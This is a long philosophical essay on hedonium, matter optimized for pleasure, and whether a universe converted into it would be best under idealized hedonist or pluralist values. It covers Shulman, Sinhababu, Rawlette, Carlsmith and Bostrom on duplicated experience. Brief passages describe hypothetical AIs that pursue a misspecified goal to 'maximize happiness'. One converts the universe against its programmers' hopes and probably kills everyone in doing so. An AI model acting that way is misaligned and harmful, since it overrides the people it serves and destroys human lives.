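# Hedonium and Other Single-Value Futures Under Idealized Values

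## What hedonium is and what it means to judge it by idealized values

Hedonium is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Philosophers use the idea to ask what a civilization that controlled most of the reachable universe should do with it. One possible answer is to turn nearly everything into hedonium. This would create a single-value future, in which nearly all resources serve one kind of good. Such a future is the best possible outcome under some careful extensions of present human values, but worth little more than an empty universe under others.

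In *Superintelligence*, his book on machines far more capable than humans, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described what such a universe might contain if an artificial intelligence had hedonism as its final goal. The machine first makes computronium, which is matter organized to compute as efficiently as possible, and then runs digital minds on it in states of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same resources, it doesn't run whole human minds. It leaves out memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (the capacity to plan and to direct attention) and may keep only the reward circuitry. It simulates that circuitry coarsely, skipping the finer workings of neurons, and looks up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them. It may also let many minds share most of their underlying machinery.

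Once the machine has taken all of these shortcuts, nobody is left in the ordinary sense of the word. Nothing in the hedonium universe sees a star, remembers an earlier moment or could report that it is happy. One small arrangement of matter, the tile, repeats across the galaxies, and each copy feels as good as that much matter can be made to feel, provided the machine has got pleasure right. Bostrom's machine takes only those shortcuts that do no harm to pleasure *by its own definition*, so with a faulty definition it could fill the universe with computation that feels like nothing. Everyone can agree that this would be a disaster, so the interesting disagreement is about the case where the bliss is real.

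Two other things are easy to confuse with the value of hedonium. The first is the harm done in creating it. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes and discusses a later passage of the book, in which Bostrom observes that existing human brains are not the most efficient source of pleasure, so converting the universe would probably kill everyone. Someone could consider that a serious objection to the conversion and still think the finished universe splendid. The second is wireheading, the direct stimulation of a brain's pleasure centres. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* relays Bostrom's plea not to dismiss wireheading out of hand, and describes someone walking through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement of a great discovery. Unlike a tile of hedonium, that person still has eyes and a past.

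### The word and its relatives

The idea of hedonium is older than the term. Pablo Stafforini's page of quotations titled *Hedonium* includes both Bostrom's passage and an 1881 sentence by the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, who compared a future science of society to celestial mechanics. Edgeworth wrote that just as physical particles obey a principle of maximum energy, each soul might come to realize "the maximum energy of pleasure".

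The modern terms come from online discussion. In June 2010, contributors to LessWrong (2010), a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, began an entry on "utilitronium", a word they had seen in the site's comments. They defined it as relatively homogeneous matter optimized for maximum utility, by analogy with computronium. Its composition therefore depends on whose utility is being maximized. For a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a powerful machine with a pointless goal, utilitronium is paperclips. Contributors later added that for more complex values, no homogeneous arrangement of matter is best, which is close to one side's whole case against hedonium.

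A separate entry covered "orgasmium", a uniform substance with limited consciousness in constant supreme bliss. One LessWrong contributor objected to treating "orgasmium" and "utilitronium" as synonyms, because utilitronium can be something that isn't sentient, such as paperclips. The site has since renamed the entry "hedonium" and kept "orgasmium" as an alternative. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, makes a similar distinction in its entry *Hedonium*. There, utilitronium can mean matter arranged to produce whatever a utilitarian considers ultimately good, such as satisfied preferences, while hedonium is matter arranged to produce pleasure.

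The same entry credits the word "hedonium" to Carl Shulman. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, was asking how someone who cares only about the sum of pleasure and pain should value humanity's survival. Life as we know it, he noted, produces feeling at a very low density. The Sun puts out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems use only part of that. A civilization that spent even a modest share of a galaxy on optimized feeling would swamp everything that humans and animals contribute. He called computronium optimized for pleasure "hedonium" and computronium optimized for pain "dolorium", and approximated the net pleasure of a colonized galaxy as

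net pleasure ≈ H × (expected hedonium) − D × (expected dolorium),

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, or per computation, and D is the pain that dolorium yields.

Shulman's default guess was that H equals D. Human experience may suggest otherwise, since the pain of a deadly injury probably exceeds the pleasure of an orgasm. Shulman's explanation is that death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one sexual act increases it, and the two feelings evolved to match. Designers of hedonium would not need to match feelings to reproductive success and could set pleasure to its maximum. One reader replied that horrific pain is easy to induce and intense pleasure hard, which Shulman attributed to the way evolved bodies happen to work. Knutsson pointed out that the comparison leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware, and that pain hardware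 might require fewer even if H and D are equal. This affects how much of each substance a divided galaxy would end up with, but it matters less to the value of a universe that is already all hedonium.

### Hedonism and pluralism

Chris Heathwood's encyclopedia article *Hedonism* defines hedonism about value as the view that only more pleasure or less pain ultimately makes a life, or the world, better. The word "ultimately" limits the claim to intrinsic value, which something has when it is good in itself. Medicine's value is instrumental, because medicine is good for the health it brings. Hedonists hold that pleasure alone has intrinsic value and pain alone intrinsic disvalue. They count every sort of pleasure, from eating chocolate to solving a problem or helping a friend. Heathwood also separates what is good *for* someone from what makes the world better. The two usually go together, but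 hedonium mainly tests the claim about the world, because few of its tiles would be anybody in particular.

Total hedonistic utilitarianism adds to hedonism the rule that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it. Heathwood reports that in Jeremy Bentham's classic version, the intrinsic value of a pleasure depends on its intensity and duration, not its source. Someone who accepts this rule and believes that hedonium is possible can easily come to want the universe made of it, since by definition no other use of the same resources gives more pleasure.

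Pluralists hold that several things are good in themselves. Heathwood's list of common candidates includes friendship, love, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic appreciation, freedom and moral virtue, and many pluralists would add variety. Pummer (2017) observes that most pluralists also accept that pleasure is good in itself, and differ from hedonists only over whether it is the only such good. A pluralist can therefore grant that the bliss in each tile of hedonium is good, but object that the other goods are missing.

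Neither side has an agreed account of what pleasure is, which affects what a tile would have to contain. On the felt-quality theory, pleasure is a single distinctive sensation, which a very simple mind might have. On attitudinal theories, an experience is pleasant because its subject likes it or wants it, so a tile must include whatever is needed to like or want something, and nobody knows how much machinery that requires.

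### Judging a future by idealized values

Most people dislike hedonium when they first hear of it. David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates ending suffering through biotechnology, thinks classical utilitarians are committed to something very like it, but he concedes in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) that the prospect leaves "almost everyone cold". (The "shockwave" is the conversion of matter spreading outward at close to light speed, carried by self-copying probes.) A first reaction may rest on ignorance, habit or a failure to imagine hedonium properly, so many philosophers prefer to ask what a person would value after an *idealization*, a procedure such as gaining full information, imagining the alternatives vividly and resolving inconsistencies. Some philosophers think that the resulting idealized values settle what is good relative to that person, and others treat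 them as the best available evidence about a truth that holds for everyone.

In the easy cases, idealization only removes a mistake. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and he wants to drink from the glass in front of him because he thinks the petrol in it is gin. Once he learns what it is, he stops wanting to drink it, although his aims have not changed. The example comes from the debate over Bernard Williams's "internal" reasons, which can move a person only through some motivation the person already has, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998). Here that motivation is the man's wish for gin, which is also why drinking the petrol would be a mistake.

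Idealization is harder when a person's aims conflict. Suppose a woman's mother has dementia and asks every afternoon whether her husband, who died years ago, is on his way. The daughter wants her mother to be happy and also not to be deceived, and she wants each for its own sake. She knows that a lie will comfort her mother, that the truth will hurt her, and that her mother will forget either by evening. More information won't help, because the daughter already knows everything relevant. To give her one coherent set of values, an idealization must weigh the two aims against each other, and philosophers dispute whether any one way of weighing them is more correct than the others.

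Judging hedonium resembles both cases. People lack relevant knowledge, because nobody has felt pleasure that intense. Shulman made this point to a reader who said that he would still care more about preventing dolorium than about creating hedonium. He answered that inexperience skews human intuitions, and that a fully informed self who had felt both extremes would probably favor preventing dolorium less strongly. Pearce responds in a similar way to people's general coldness toward hedonium. He traces it partly to the thought that undifferentiated bliss "wouldn't be me", and notes that people rarely complain of losing themselves in sexual ecstasy or wish that it ended sooner. These arguments that reflection would warm people to hedonium may well persuade some. They are less persuasive to someone in the daughter's position, who grants that the bliss would be superb but also cares about love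 or knowledge for its own sake.

### Reflection and selection

A universe can become uniform without anyone having judged that it should. Suppose many independent groups settle a galaxy with no common authority, and none of them wants it to become uniform. Groups that put all their spare energy into copying themselves leave more descendants than groups that use some of it for music or bliss. After enough generations, the copiers own nearly everything, and the galaxy may be as uniform as one filled with hedonium.

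Competition of this kind would probably work against hedonium. A commenter on Shulman's essay, writing as Hedonic Treader, argued that ordinary selection favours whatever reproduces best over wireheads, so both hedonium and dolorium would stay rare in a loosely coordinated galaxy. He added that a faction known to care about pleasure gives its rivals a reason to threaten it with dolorium. Pearce reaches a similar view from psychology. He argues that intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad signals, and that bliss that never varies carries no signal. He therefore expects selection against any disposition to constant ecstasy, but thinks a life of rising and falling well-being could maintain itself. Both arguments are speculative, and both assume that rivals remain. A single power without competitors could build hedonium and leave its upkeep to machines that feel nothing.

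So if a universe of hedonium ever exists, somebody probably built it, perhaps by accident. The LessWrong entry gives the example of an artificial intelligence programmed to "maximize happiness", which might fill the universe with hedonium when its programmers had hoped for something richer. Whether a future comes about through selection or by accident, hedonists and pluralists can both object that nobody wanted the result.

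The complaint fails against people who choose hedonium after reflection, if they have all the relevant facts, have taken as long as they like, have heard every objection, and judge this universe the best they could make. The subject here is simplification that results from this kind of reflection. Anyone who still objects to the outcome has to object to the values behind it.

### The puzzle

Ruth and Daniel sit on the board of a hospice. Ruth is a hedonist and Daniel is a pluralist, but in ten years they have hardly ever voted differently. Both want generous pain relief, open visiting hours, a garden and a piano, and both think patients should hear the truth about their condition if they ask for it. Heathwood's account of the two theories explains why they agree. Most people enjoy friendship, knowledge and music, so hedonists accept that these things typically make lives better, and value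 them as means to pleasure. Daniel values them as means and also for themselves. This difference rarely affects a vote as long as pleasure and the other goods occur together.

Ruth's and Daniel's values diverge completely over a universe of hedonium, which has as much pleasure as physics allows and none of the other things on Daniel's list. Suppose they each reflect with full information and no hurry, starting from the values that have served them well on the board. They then rate futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future, the one that would result if things went exceptionally well, is 1. Ruth may rate the hedonium universe at 1 or very near it, and Daniel may rate it close to 0. Their ten years of agreement didn't reveal this difference because it affects almost none of the decisions a hospice board makes.

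Ruth and Daniel might each have accepted beforehand that a future is good enough if our idealized values would endorse it. This kind of rule is an endorsement threshold: it sets how well a future must score on idealized values to count as acceptable. The hedonium universe passes under Ruth's idealized values but fails under Daniel's, so they would have to settle whose values "our" refers to before they could use the rule.

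## The hedonist case for a universe of pleasure

Ruth can get from her views about the hospice to a universe of hedonium in five steps. As premises, they are:

1. Hedonism. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. Impartiality. A given amount of pleasure is equally good whoever feels it, and wherever and whenever they feel it.
3. Addition. The value of a universe is the total pleasure in it minus the total pain.
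4. Scarcity. A civilization can use only a finite amount of matter and energy.
5. Efficiency. One arrangement of matter yields more pleasure per unit of resources than any other, and each further copy yields as much as the first.

Ruth concludes that the best universe within a civilization's reach consists of copies of that arrangement, which is hedonium by definition. The proof takes a few lines. Let R be the civilization's resources, and let h be the net pleasure that one unit of resources yields as hedonium, after paying for construction and upkeep. Suppose the civilization divides R among several uses. It gives r₁ units to cities, which yield p₁ per unit, r₂ units to forests, which yield p₂ per unit, and so on. By hedonism, impartiality and addition,

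value of the universe = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Scarcity means the r's add up to at most R, and efficiency means no p is greater than h. So the value can't exceed h × R, and the civilization reaches that figure only if it turns every unit into hedonium.

The same arithmetic shows how much value the civilization loses, on Ruth's view, by making an exception for human lives. Suppose it sets aside a share s of its resources for them, which yields p per unit, and turns the rest into hedonium. On the 0-to-1 scale that she and Daniel used, Ruth scores the result at 1 − s(1 − p/h). If s is 1 percent and human lives yield next to nothing by comparison, the score is about 0.99, and she would hardly mind the loss. If all the resources go to human lives, the score falls to p/h, which is tiny if Shulman was right about the low density of feeling in life as we know it. Ruth would then have to give a galaxy full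 of people, all as happy as the happiest people alive today, a score close to 0, similar to the score Daniel gives hedonium.

### Who denies which premise

Daniel rejects hedonism. So does anyone who thinks that satisfied preferences are good in themselves even when they bring no enjoyment.

Egoists reject impartiality because each holds that only their own pleasure gives them a reason to act. Other people reject it because they think making existing people happy improves the world but creating new happy people does not. They would rarely disagree with Ruth at the hospice, where the patients already exist. But almost every mind in a universe of hedonium would be new, so on their view the conversion would do hardly any good.

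Some hedonists reject addition. According to Neil Sinhababu's *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Roger Crisp traces all reasons for action to pleasure but adds principles about how to distribute it. Stuart Rachels, in *Hedonic Value*, comes closer to Ruth. He argues that all pleasures are good in themselves, that everyone has reason to promote them, and that the pleasure a possible person would feel is a reason to create her. Yet he denies that "hedonically better than" is transitive. On his view, A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A isn't better than C. A ranking by totals must be transitive, so if Rachels is right, addition is false, and there may be no best universe, whether of hedonium or anything else. Other hedonists doubt that identical pleasures add up.

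Few people dispute scarcity, since the expansion of space puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. Efficiency is more open to doubt. People often question it because they think the best pleasures need a rich mind, but they can accept efficiency and expect a larger tile. If the greatest bliss per unit takes a brain's worth of memory and language, or a city of friends, the civilization should repeat brains or cities. The result would still be hedonium, though it might look much less bleak than Bostrom's stripped-down reward circuits.

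The efficiency argument fails if pleasures have no common scale. Some philosophers think that the pleasure of a massage and the pleasure of a friend's success have nothing in common as feelings. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, disagrees, but he accepts that if they were right, each basic flavour of pleasure would have its own kind of goodness, and hedonism would become a sort of pluralism. "The most pleasure per unit of resources" would then have no single meaning. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* defends a common scale by citing research by Michel Cabanac and others, in which people rated bodily and mental pleasures on one scale and then tended to choose whatever gave the highest total by their own ratings. Rawlette adds that the opiates that make pain less unpleasant also reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their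 companions. These findings make a common scale more plausible, but people can also rate novels and holidays from one to ten without supposing that the two share an ingredient.

### Sidgwick's appeal to reflection

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic argument for hedonism about value in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), appealing to reflection. In a passage that Rachels quotes, Sidgwick considers bodily processes purely as movements of particles. He can't see how such movements could be good or bad in themselves, or why anyone should want them to last longer. He infers that whatever is ultimately desirable in human life must belong to consciousness.

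Rachels points out that this came easily to Sidgwick, who thought mind and body were separate. Physicalists have a harder time, because for them a brain is only "rearranged dirt", and dirt doesn't matter. Hedonium is also rearranged dirt on this view, so Ruth has to hold that some rearranged dirt feels like something and that the feeling matters, whatever it is made of.

Sidgwick still had to show that pleasure is the only thing that makes consciousness valuable. A pluralist can agree that an unconscious universe would be worthless but hold that knowing the truth is a better conscious state than being pleasantly deceived. Sidgwick asked his readers to consider calmly whether they could justify pursuing truth, beauty or freedom if it made no conscious being happier, and he thought they could not. He admitted that many cultivated people treat knowledge and art as ends apart from the pleasure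 they give, but he observed that people ordinarily praise such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce.

That observation doesn't show whether Ruth or Daniel is right, and neither did their votes at the hospice, because knowledge and pleasure usually occur together. Hedonium would have pleasure without knowledge, and most people's judgment about it contradicts Sidgwick's view. His followers therefore need a reason to distrust that judgment.

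### The Reliability Argument

In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu offers such a reason by asking which of the mental processes that produce moral beliefs are reliable. He calls this the Reliability Argument.

The reliability of a process is the share of its beliefs that are true. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should be 95.4 percent confident in it.

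Sinhababu then claims that introspection, or looking inward to find out what an experience is like, is reliable and produces the belief that pleasure is good. Someone looking at a lemon can tell that the experience is bright, and Sinhababu thinks someone feeling pleasure can likewise tell that it is good. People can make mistakes about their own experience, but doubting introspection in general would be about as radical as doubting eyesight. Galileo found his telescope accurate about distant things on Earth, so he could trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Sinhababu argues that introspection, being reliable about brightness, can be trusted about goodness in the same way.

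Finally, Sinhababu argues that no other source of basic moral beliefs is reliable, because people disagree too much. If two societies give opposite answers to each of a hundred moral questions, at least a hundred of the two hundred answers are false. A single faculty that produced them all would be right at most half the time. As an example of actual disagreement, Sinhababu cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they insulted him and his mother and slept with her suitors. Nobody in the poem finds this worth avenging, and it is part of the happy ending. Sinhababu also cites genocide, which many societies have thought permissible or even obligatory.

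One objection is that people agree on morality and differ only about the facts. Sinhababu thinks that people's moral beliefs often shape their factual ones instead. For example, people who already believe that men should rule over women will easily believe that women are less rational. Another objection is that some moral beliefs are nearly universal, such as the belief that one should provide for one's elderly parents. He replies that parents strongly influence their children's moral education, which would explain the agreement whether or not the belief is true.

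Many philosophers recommend idealizing values through reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until they cohere. Sinhababu objects that coherence with beliefs one ought to give up justifies nothing. Daniel could make his values consistent and still value friendship and knowledge only because he started out valuing them. Sinhababu thinks a better idealization would first discard every moral belief that came from an unreliable process, and that pleasure would then be the only good left.

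The argument has at least two gaps. First, the examples of disagreement don't bear directly on Daniel's list. Disputes about genocide, slavery and the killing of the servant women are mostly about who counts morally and what people may do to them. They provide little evidence on whether friendship or knowledge is good, and on that question the Greeks were probably closer to Daniel than to Ruth. Sinhababu can reply that the same untrustworthy faculty produced all of these beliefs, but a faculty can be bad at judging outsiders and better at judging what makes a life go well. He would have to explain away the value of friendship separately, as he does with the duty to parents.

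The other gap is between doubting that there are moral facts beyond pleasure and denying it. Sinhababu describes his view as doubt, but Ruth's proof requires denial, because it assigns a value of exactly zero to everything on Daniel's list except pleasure. Sinhababu tries to close the gap by appealing to simplicity. Chemists identified water with H₂O before they had tested all water, because this was simpler than supposing that two different things always occur together. He thinks ethicists could identify goodness with pleasure for the same reason.

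### Debunking from evolution

Hedonists can also use evolution to discredit rival intuitions. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if those beliefs were also true. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use this kind of argument selectively in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), their defence of Sidgwick. They discount intuitions that favour oneself and one's kin, which evolution readily explains. But they think reason must have led people to the principle that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, because evolution doesn't readily explain it. This argument mainly supports impartiality, but they also lean toward hedonism, partly because people who have always found knowledge and contact with reality useful may come to value them for their own sake.

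One objection is that evolution explains the appeal of pleasure at least as well, since creatures that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants than creatures that didn't. Sinhababu replies that the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of introspection, and that selection favoured accurate introspection because an animal that couldn't tell what it was experiencing would form poor beliefs about its surroundings. This reply works only if introspection detects that pleasure is *good*, not merely that it is pleasant. An animal needs to notice that food tastes nice, but it gains nothing from also believing that this makes the universe better.

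These arguments also assume that there is an objective moral truth, which people's intuitions can get wrong. Sinhababu acknowledges this assumption and sets aside the philosophers who deny it. The assumption matters here because idealized values can be understood in two ways. If they are evidence about a truth that holds for everyone, then learning that a value came from a process that was not influenced by that truth is a reason to drop it. But if they settle what is good relative to the person, there is no such truth, and a father who learns that natural selection gave him his love for his daughter hasn't discovered that the love is a mistake.

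### Is goodness the same thing as pleasure?

Two further arguments try to show that "good" and "pleasant" pick out one and the same thing. Sinhababu calls his the Universality Argument. Most ethicists begin by asking how people should act, and he begins by asking how they should feel. His premises, in plain words, are:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being that can have moral feelings such as hope and horror.
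2. Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
3. The only thing that makes every such being's pleasure accurate is pleasure.

It follows that pleasure and goodness are the same. Sinhababu thinks feelings can be accurate because they represent the world, as sights and sounds do. He cites experiments in which bad smells or annoying typography led people to judge unsavoury actions more harshly, much as yellow light can make someone believe that a white wall is yellow. He also observes that many representations are accurate because they resemble their objects. A good portrait looks like the sitter, "vroom vroom" sounds like a car, and empathy is accurate when both people feel the same. Hope is a pleasant feeling, so it is accurate when it represents something else that is pleasant.

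The last step is the weakest, because many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. A barometer needle doesn't resemble the weather, and a woman's hope that her son is telling the truth seems to be accurate if he is telling the truth, however he feels while doing it. Sinhababu chooses resemblance because it gives every possible being the same standard, whereas standards based on culture or on the usual causes of a feeling vary from one being to another. That may persuade someone who thinks morality must be universal in this strong sense, but anyone else can treat the oddity of the third premise as evidence against the other two.

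Rawlette argues more directly. Her view, which she calls analytic hedonism, is that pleasure is good by definition. On this view, a scientist listing all the qualities of conscious experience would find, besides colours, sounds and smells, one quality that can only be described as "good" and another that can only be described as "bad". Rawlette thinks we get our concepts of good and bad from feeling these qualities, and that without them we would have no idea what it meant for something to have value in itself.

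The standard objection comes from G. E. Moore, who observed that "Is pleasure good?" seems an open question while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can be bad on the whole because it leads to misery later, or because it shows a dangerous disposition, so it makes sense to ask whether it is good. But she thinks it makes no sense to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, and that we would suspect anyone who said so of not knowing what "pleasant" meant.

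Daniel would suspect the same thing. He agrees that there is something good in every pleasure, so this test doesn't distinguish his view from Rawlette's. She can rule out his view only if it is confused to say that friendship is good in itself, apart from how it feels. Most competent speakers don't find that claim confused, although many think it is false.

### Other people's pleasure

Ruth also needs impartiality and addition, and introspection may seem to support neither, because nobody can introspect anyone else's pleasure. A reader of an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected to hedonism in general on this ground, arguing that only my own pain exists for me, so I can't learn from experiencing it that I have a duty to relieve yours.

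Sinhababu answers by analogy. When I notice that my experience of a sound has a certain volume, I expect your experiences of sound to have volume too. Likewise, if I notice that my pleasure is good, I should expect yours to be good. The analogy works if the goodness belongs to the feeling itself. An egoist will say I notice that my pleasure is good *for me*, and will readily agree that yours is good for you.

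Rawlette gives three reasons for going further:

- Pain doesn't present itself as a problem for the sufferer alone. Someone in agony feels that anyone who could help ought to.
- The feeling of badness contains no reference to any particular agent. Pain gives people reasons to act because actions can cause or prevent it, and this is as true of a bystander's actions as of the sufferer's.
- Nothing seems to bind the moments of one life together deeply enough to make my future pain count for me in a way that yours doesn't. If I have reason to spare myself pain next year, I have as much reason to spare you.

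The last of these is especially useful to a defender of hedonium, because most tiles would not belong to anyone in particular. If lives are only webs of connected experiences, a good moment is no less valuable for being unconnected to others.

Rawlette also denies that the source of a pleasure affects its value. On her view, even a torturer's enjoyment is good in itself, although the harm done by the disposition behind it far outweighs that good. Nelson (2020) defends a version of addition within a single life, whose welfare is in principle just its pleasure minus its pain. In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, written as Sharon Hewitt (2008), Rawlette applied addition to everyone's experiences. She argued that aiming at anything other than the greatest total balance of good experience over bad arbitrarily ignores some of those experiences.

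### Why the scene repels people

A hedonist still has to address the coldness toward such a universe that Pearce noticed in almost everyone. A train passenger sitting motionless with her eyes closed and her headphones on may be the dullest sight in the carriage to the man opposite, but she is listening to the choir come in, in a piece she has loved since childhood. If he judged her journey by how it looks, he would be badly wrong about it.

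Ruth thinks people misjudge hedonium when they imagine a dark universe full of identical chips, feel bored or lonely at the thought, and conclude that the universe itself is boring and lonely. Boredom and loneliness are unpleasant, so no tile of hedonium can contain them. Rawlette's general rule is that the value of a state of affairs depends on the feelings people have in it, and has no necessary connection to the feelings people have when they think about it. Sinhababu's theory of accurate feelings also implies that someone who feels horror at hedonium is misperceiving it, because horror is unpleasant and hedonium is pleasant.

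Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but his *Against meta-ethical hedonism* describes the view from inside better than most hedonists do. He thinks that people who scorn optimized pleasure are picturing a twitching rat on a drip. He writes that the pleasure would seem, to anyone who could feel it, to be "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love".

A hedonist can therefore predict that people with full information and vivid imagination would stop calling hedonium dull, because they would know what the bliss is like and could imagine it from within. They might still dislike the thought of it. Sinhababu expects hedonism to keep feeling wrong even to hedonists, just as an optical illusion keeps looking the same to people who have measured the lines. If he is right, an idealization based on how people react after reflection could give the wrong answer, and it would have to be based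 on what they believe instead.

This is a good reply to anyone whose only complaint is that hedonium looks dreary. But Daniel never doubted the bliss. He can accept Carlsmith's description and still object that there is no joke to laugh at and no one to love, and he can't tell whether anything is missing by looking at hedonium from inside.

### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith allows that there may be good arguments for hedonism, but he thinks one popular argument fails. According to this argument, people have uniquely direct access to the value of pleasure, so they can be sure of that value and of no other. He calls this position meta-ethical hedonism. For the sake of argument, he grants that people are directly acquainted with their own experiences and that all pleasures share a distinctive feel.

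In his test case, a man called Wendell is strongly convinced that the pleasure of sinking into a hot bath is good. His neighbour Phoebe has refused in front of a notary ever to enter a machine that would feed her pleasant illusions. Another neighbour, Allan, has drugged her and put her in one because he is convinced that she will enjoy it more than her life. Wendell is also strongly convinced that this is deeply wrong, because Phoebe refused. The meta-ethical hedonist tells him to keep his conviction about the bath and discard the one about Phoebe, since he is in direct contact with the pleasure but not with the wrong.

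Carlsmith asks what Wendell is in contact with. Suppose first that goodness is something beyond the descriptive facts, including the facts about how experiences feel. Then being in contact with how the bath feels doesn't put Wendell in contact with its goodness. If eating bricks were good and pleasure were not, the bath would feel the same and Wendell would be just as convinced that it was good. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing has value, can agree that the bath feels good but deny that it is good. The hedonist could claim that people have a special faculty for perceiving value itself, but then Wendell could claim to be using that faculty when he thinks about Phoebe.

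If goodness is instead one of the descriptive facts, somebody has to work out which one, and Wendell can't do that by examining his bath. He needs an account of how the word "good" comes to refer to one thing and not another. Carlsmith credits Rawlette with such an account but thinks her argument depends entirely on it. Once she has defined goodness as the way pleasure feels, "Wendell is acquainted with the goodness of his bath" means only that he is acquainted with its pleasantness. One can accept that and still reject the definition.

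The same objection applies to Sinhababu's comparison with a lemon. The brightness of yellow is part of how yellow looks, so introspection is the right way to find it. Ruth and Daniel disagree about whether goodness, in the sense relevant to deciding what to do with a universe, is part of how pleasure feels. Galileo could trust his telescope about the moons of Jupiter because it was reliable about distant objects. Sinhababu's argument similarly requires value to be the kind of thing that can be observed by introspection.

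Sinhababu anticipated this objection in his 2023 essay, where he replies that his two arguments support each other. If someone objects that introspection can't detect value, he answers that the Universality Argument shows value is identical to pleasure, which introspection certainly can detect. If someone objects to the Universality Argument that pleasure isn't the only good, he answers that the Reliability Argument shows beliefs in other goods come from untrustworthy sources. Two arguments can legitimately support each other if each has some force of its own. But the first reply concedes Carlsmith's main point, because it counts introspection as moral evidence only on the grounds that pleasure and goodness are identical, and introspection didn't establish that identity.

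I think the best reply for a hedonist like Ruth is to stop claiming special access and defend the identity of goodness with pleasure as a scientific hypothesis. The claim that water is H₂O sounded strange at first, and nobody discovered it by looking harder at water, but people accepted it because it explained so much. Sinhababu makes this comparison and thinks that identifying goodness with pleasure explains why every possible being, whatever its culture or species, should be horrified by suffering, without adding anything mysterious to the natural world.

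That is a respectable position, and Carlsmith's essay doesn't refute it, but it does change what Ruth has to show. She can no longer say that Daniel would agree with her if he just paid attention to his own experience. She has to show that her hypothesis explains our moral beliefs better than his does, including Wendell's belief about Phoebe. She can dismiss that belief as an error only if she has independent reason to distrust it. Without special access, her own belief that pleasure is good appears to come from the same faculty as Wendell's belief, so an argument from disagreement that discredits his belief also threatens hers.

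## Hedonists who doubt that uniform bliss is best

Someone who believes that only pleasure is good can still doubt that a universe of identical blissful minds is best. *Hedonium is AI alignment*, an essay that proposes hedonium as the goal for advanced machines, describes a universe full of devices that each simulate "an enlightened monk at peak bliss". A hedonist could think that a second identical simulation adds no value, that the device is too simple to feel anything, or that the same energy could produce more pleasure in another way.

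### Whether copies count

Suppose a civilization builds a billion tiles, identical down to the atom, and each goes through the same second of bliss, worth one unit of pleasure. If every tile has its own experience, the tiles produce a billion units in total. If identical tiles share a single experience, they produce only one unit, and the other 999,999,999 tiles add nothing.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defines Duplication as the thesis that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, and Unification as the thesis that they have only one. He accepts Duplication, mainly because Unification has consequences that are hard to believe. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Bostrom also considers an infinite universe, which he thinks the cosmological data make quite likely. Random processes in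 such a universe would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did, so if Unification is true, nobody could cause any pleasure or pain. Ruth would then have no reason to build hedonium or to refill a patient's morphine.

Bruno, a participant in a 2008 mailing-list discussion of the paper, called the infinite-universe argument "wishful thinking". He thought ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. But Bostrom also has an argument that doesn't appeal to ethics. Physicists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a small fraction of observers would measure 3.1 by chance, but physicists can trust their own reading because nearly everyone who measures the radiation gets the right answer. Counting observers this way assumes Duplication. If each possible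 experience occurs exactly once, however many brains have it, readings of 2.7 are no more common than readings of 3.1 and give physicists no evidence about the temperature.

Unification would also make a person's consciousness depend on events that have no effect on that person. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had. Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains on an operating table swapping small parts until all their matter had changed places. Zuboff argued that if you began as one of them, you never moved but ended up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there could be two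 streams of experience on the table throughout.

These arguments make Duplication the better bet, but Ruth may not be certain of it. Suppose she could make the bliss in every tile feel slightly different, at a cost of 10 percent of the pleasure. A billion varied tiles would be worth 900 million units whichever thesis is true. A billion identical tiles would be worth a billion units if Duplication is true and one unit if it is false. If p is the probability that Duplication is true, then

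expected value of identical tiles = p × 1,000,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1.

This is less than 900 million whenever p is below about 0.9. If variety reduced the pleasure by only 1 percent, Ruth would have to be 99 percent sure of Duplication before she preferred identical tiles. So even a modest doubt about copies can be a good reason to increase the number of distinct tiles, though she would still want to fill the universe with pleasure.

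Designers who rely on duplication must also make sure that their copies are separate. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. He draws an imaginary plane down the middle of every wire, inserts a thin insulator there, and then pulls the halves apart. By the end, one experience has become two. Drawing a plane changes nothing, and the distance between the halves shouldn't matter once they work independently, so he concludes that the second experience begins when the insulator goes in. From then on, each half would run independently if its inputs changed. Doubling every component isn't enough if the signals merge again before the next component, because the machine still performs only one computation.

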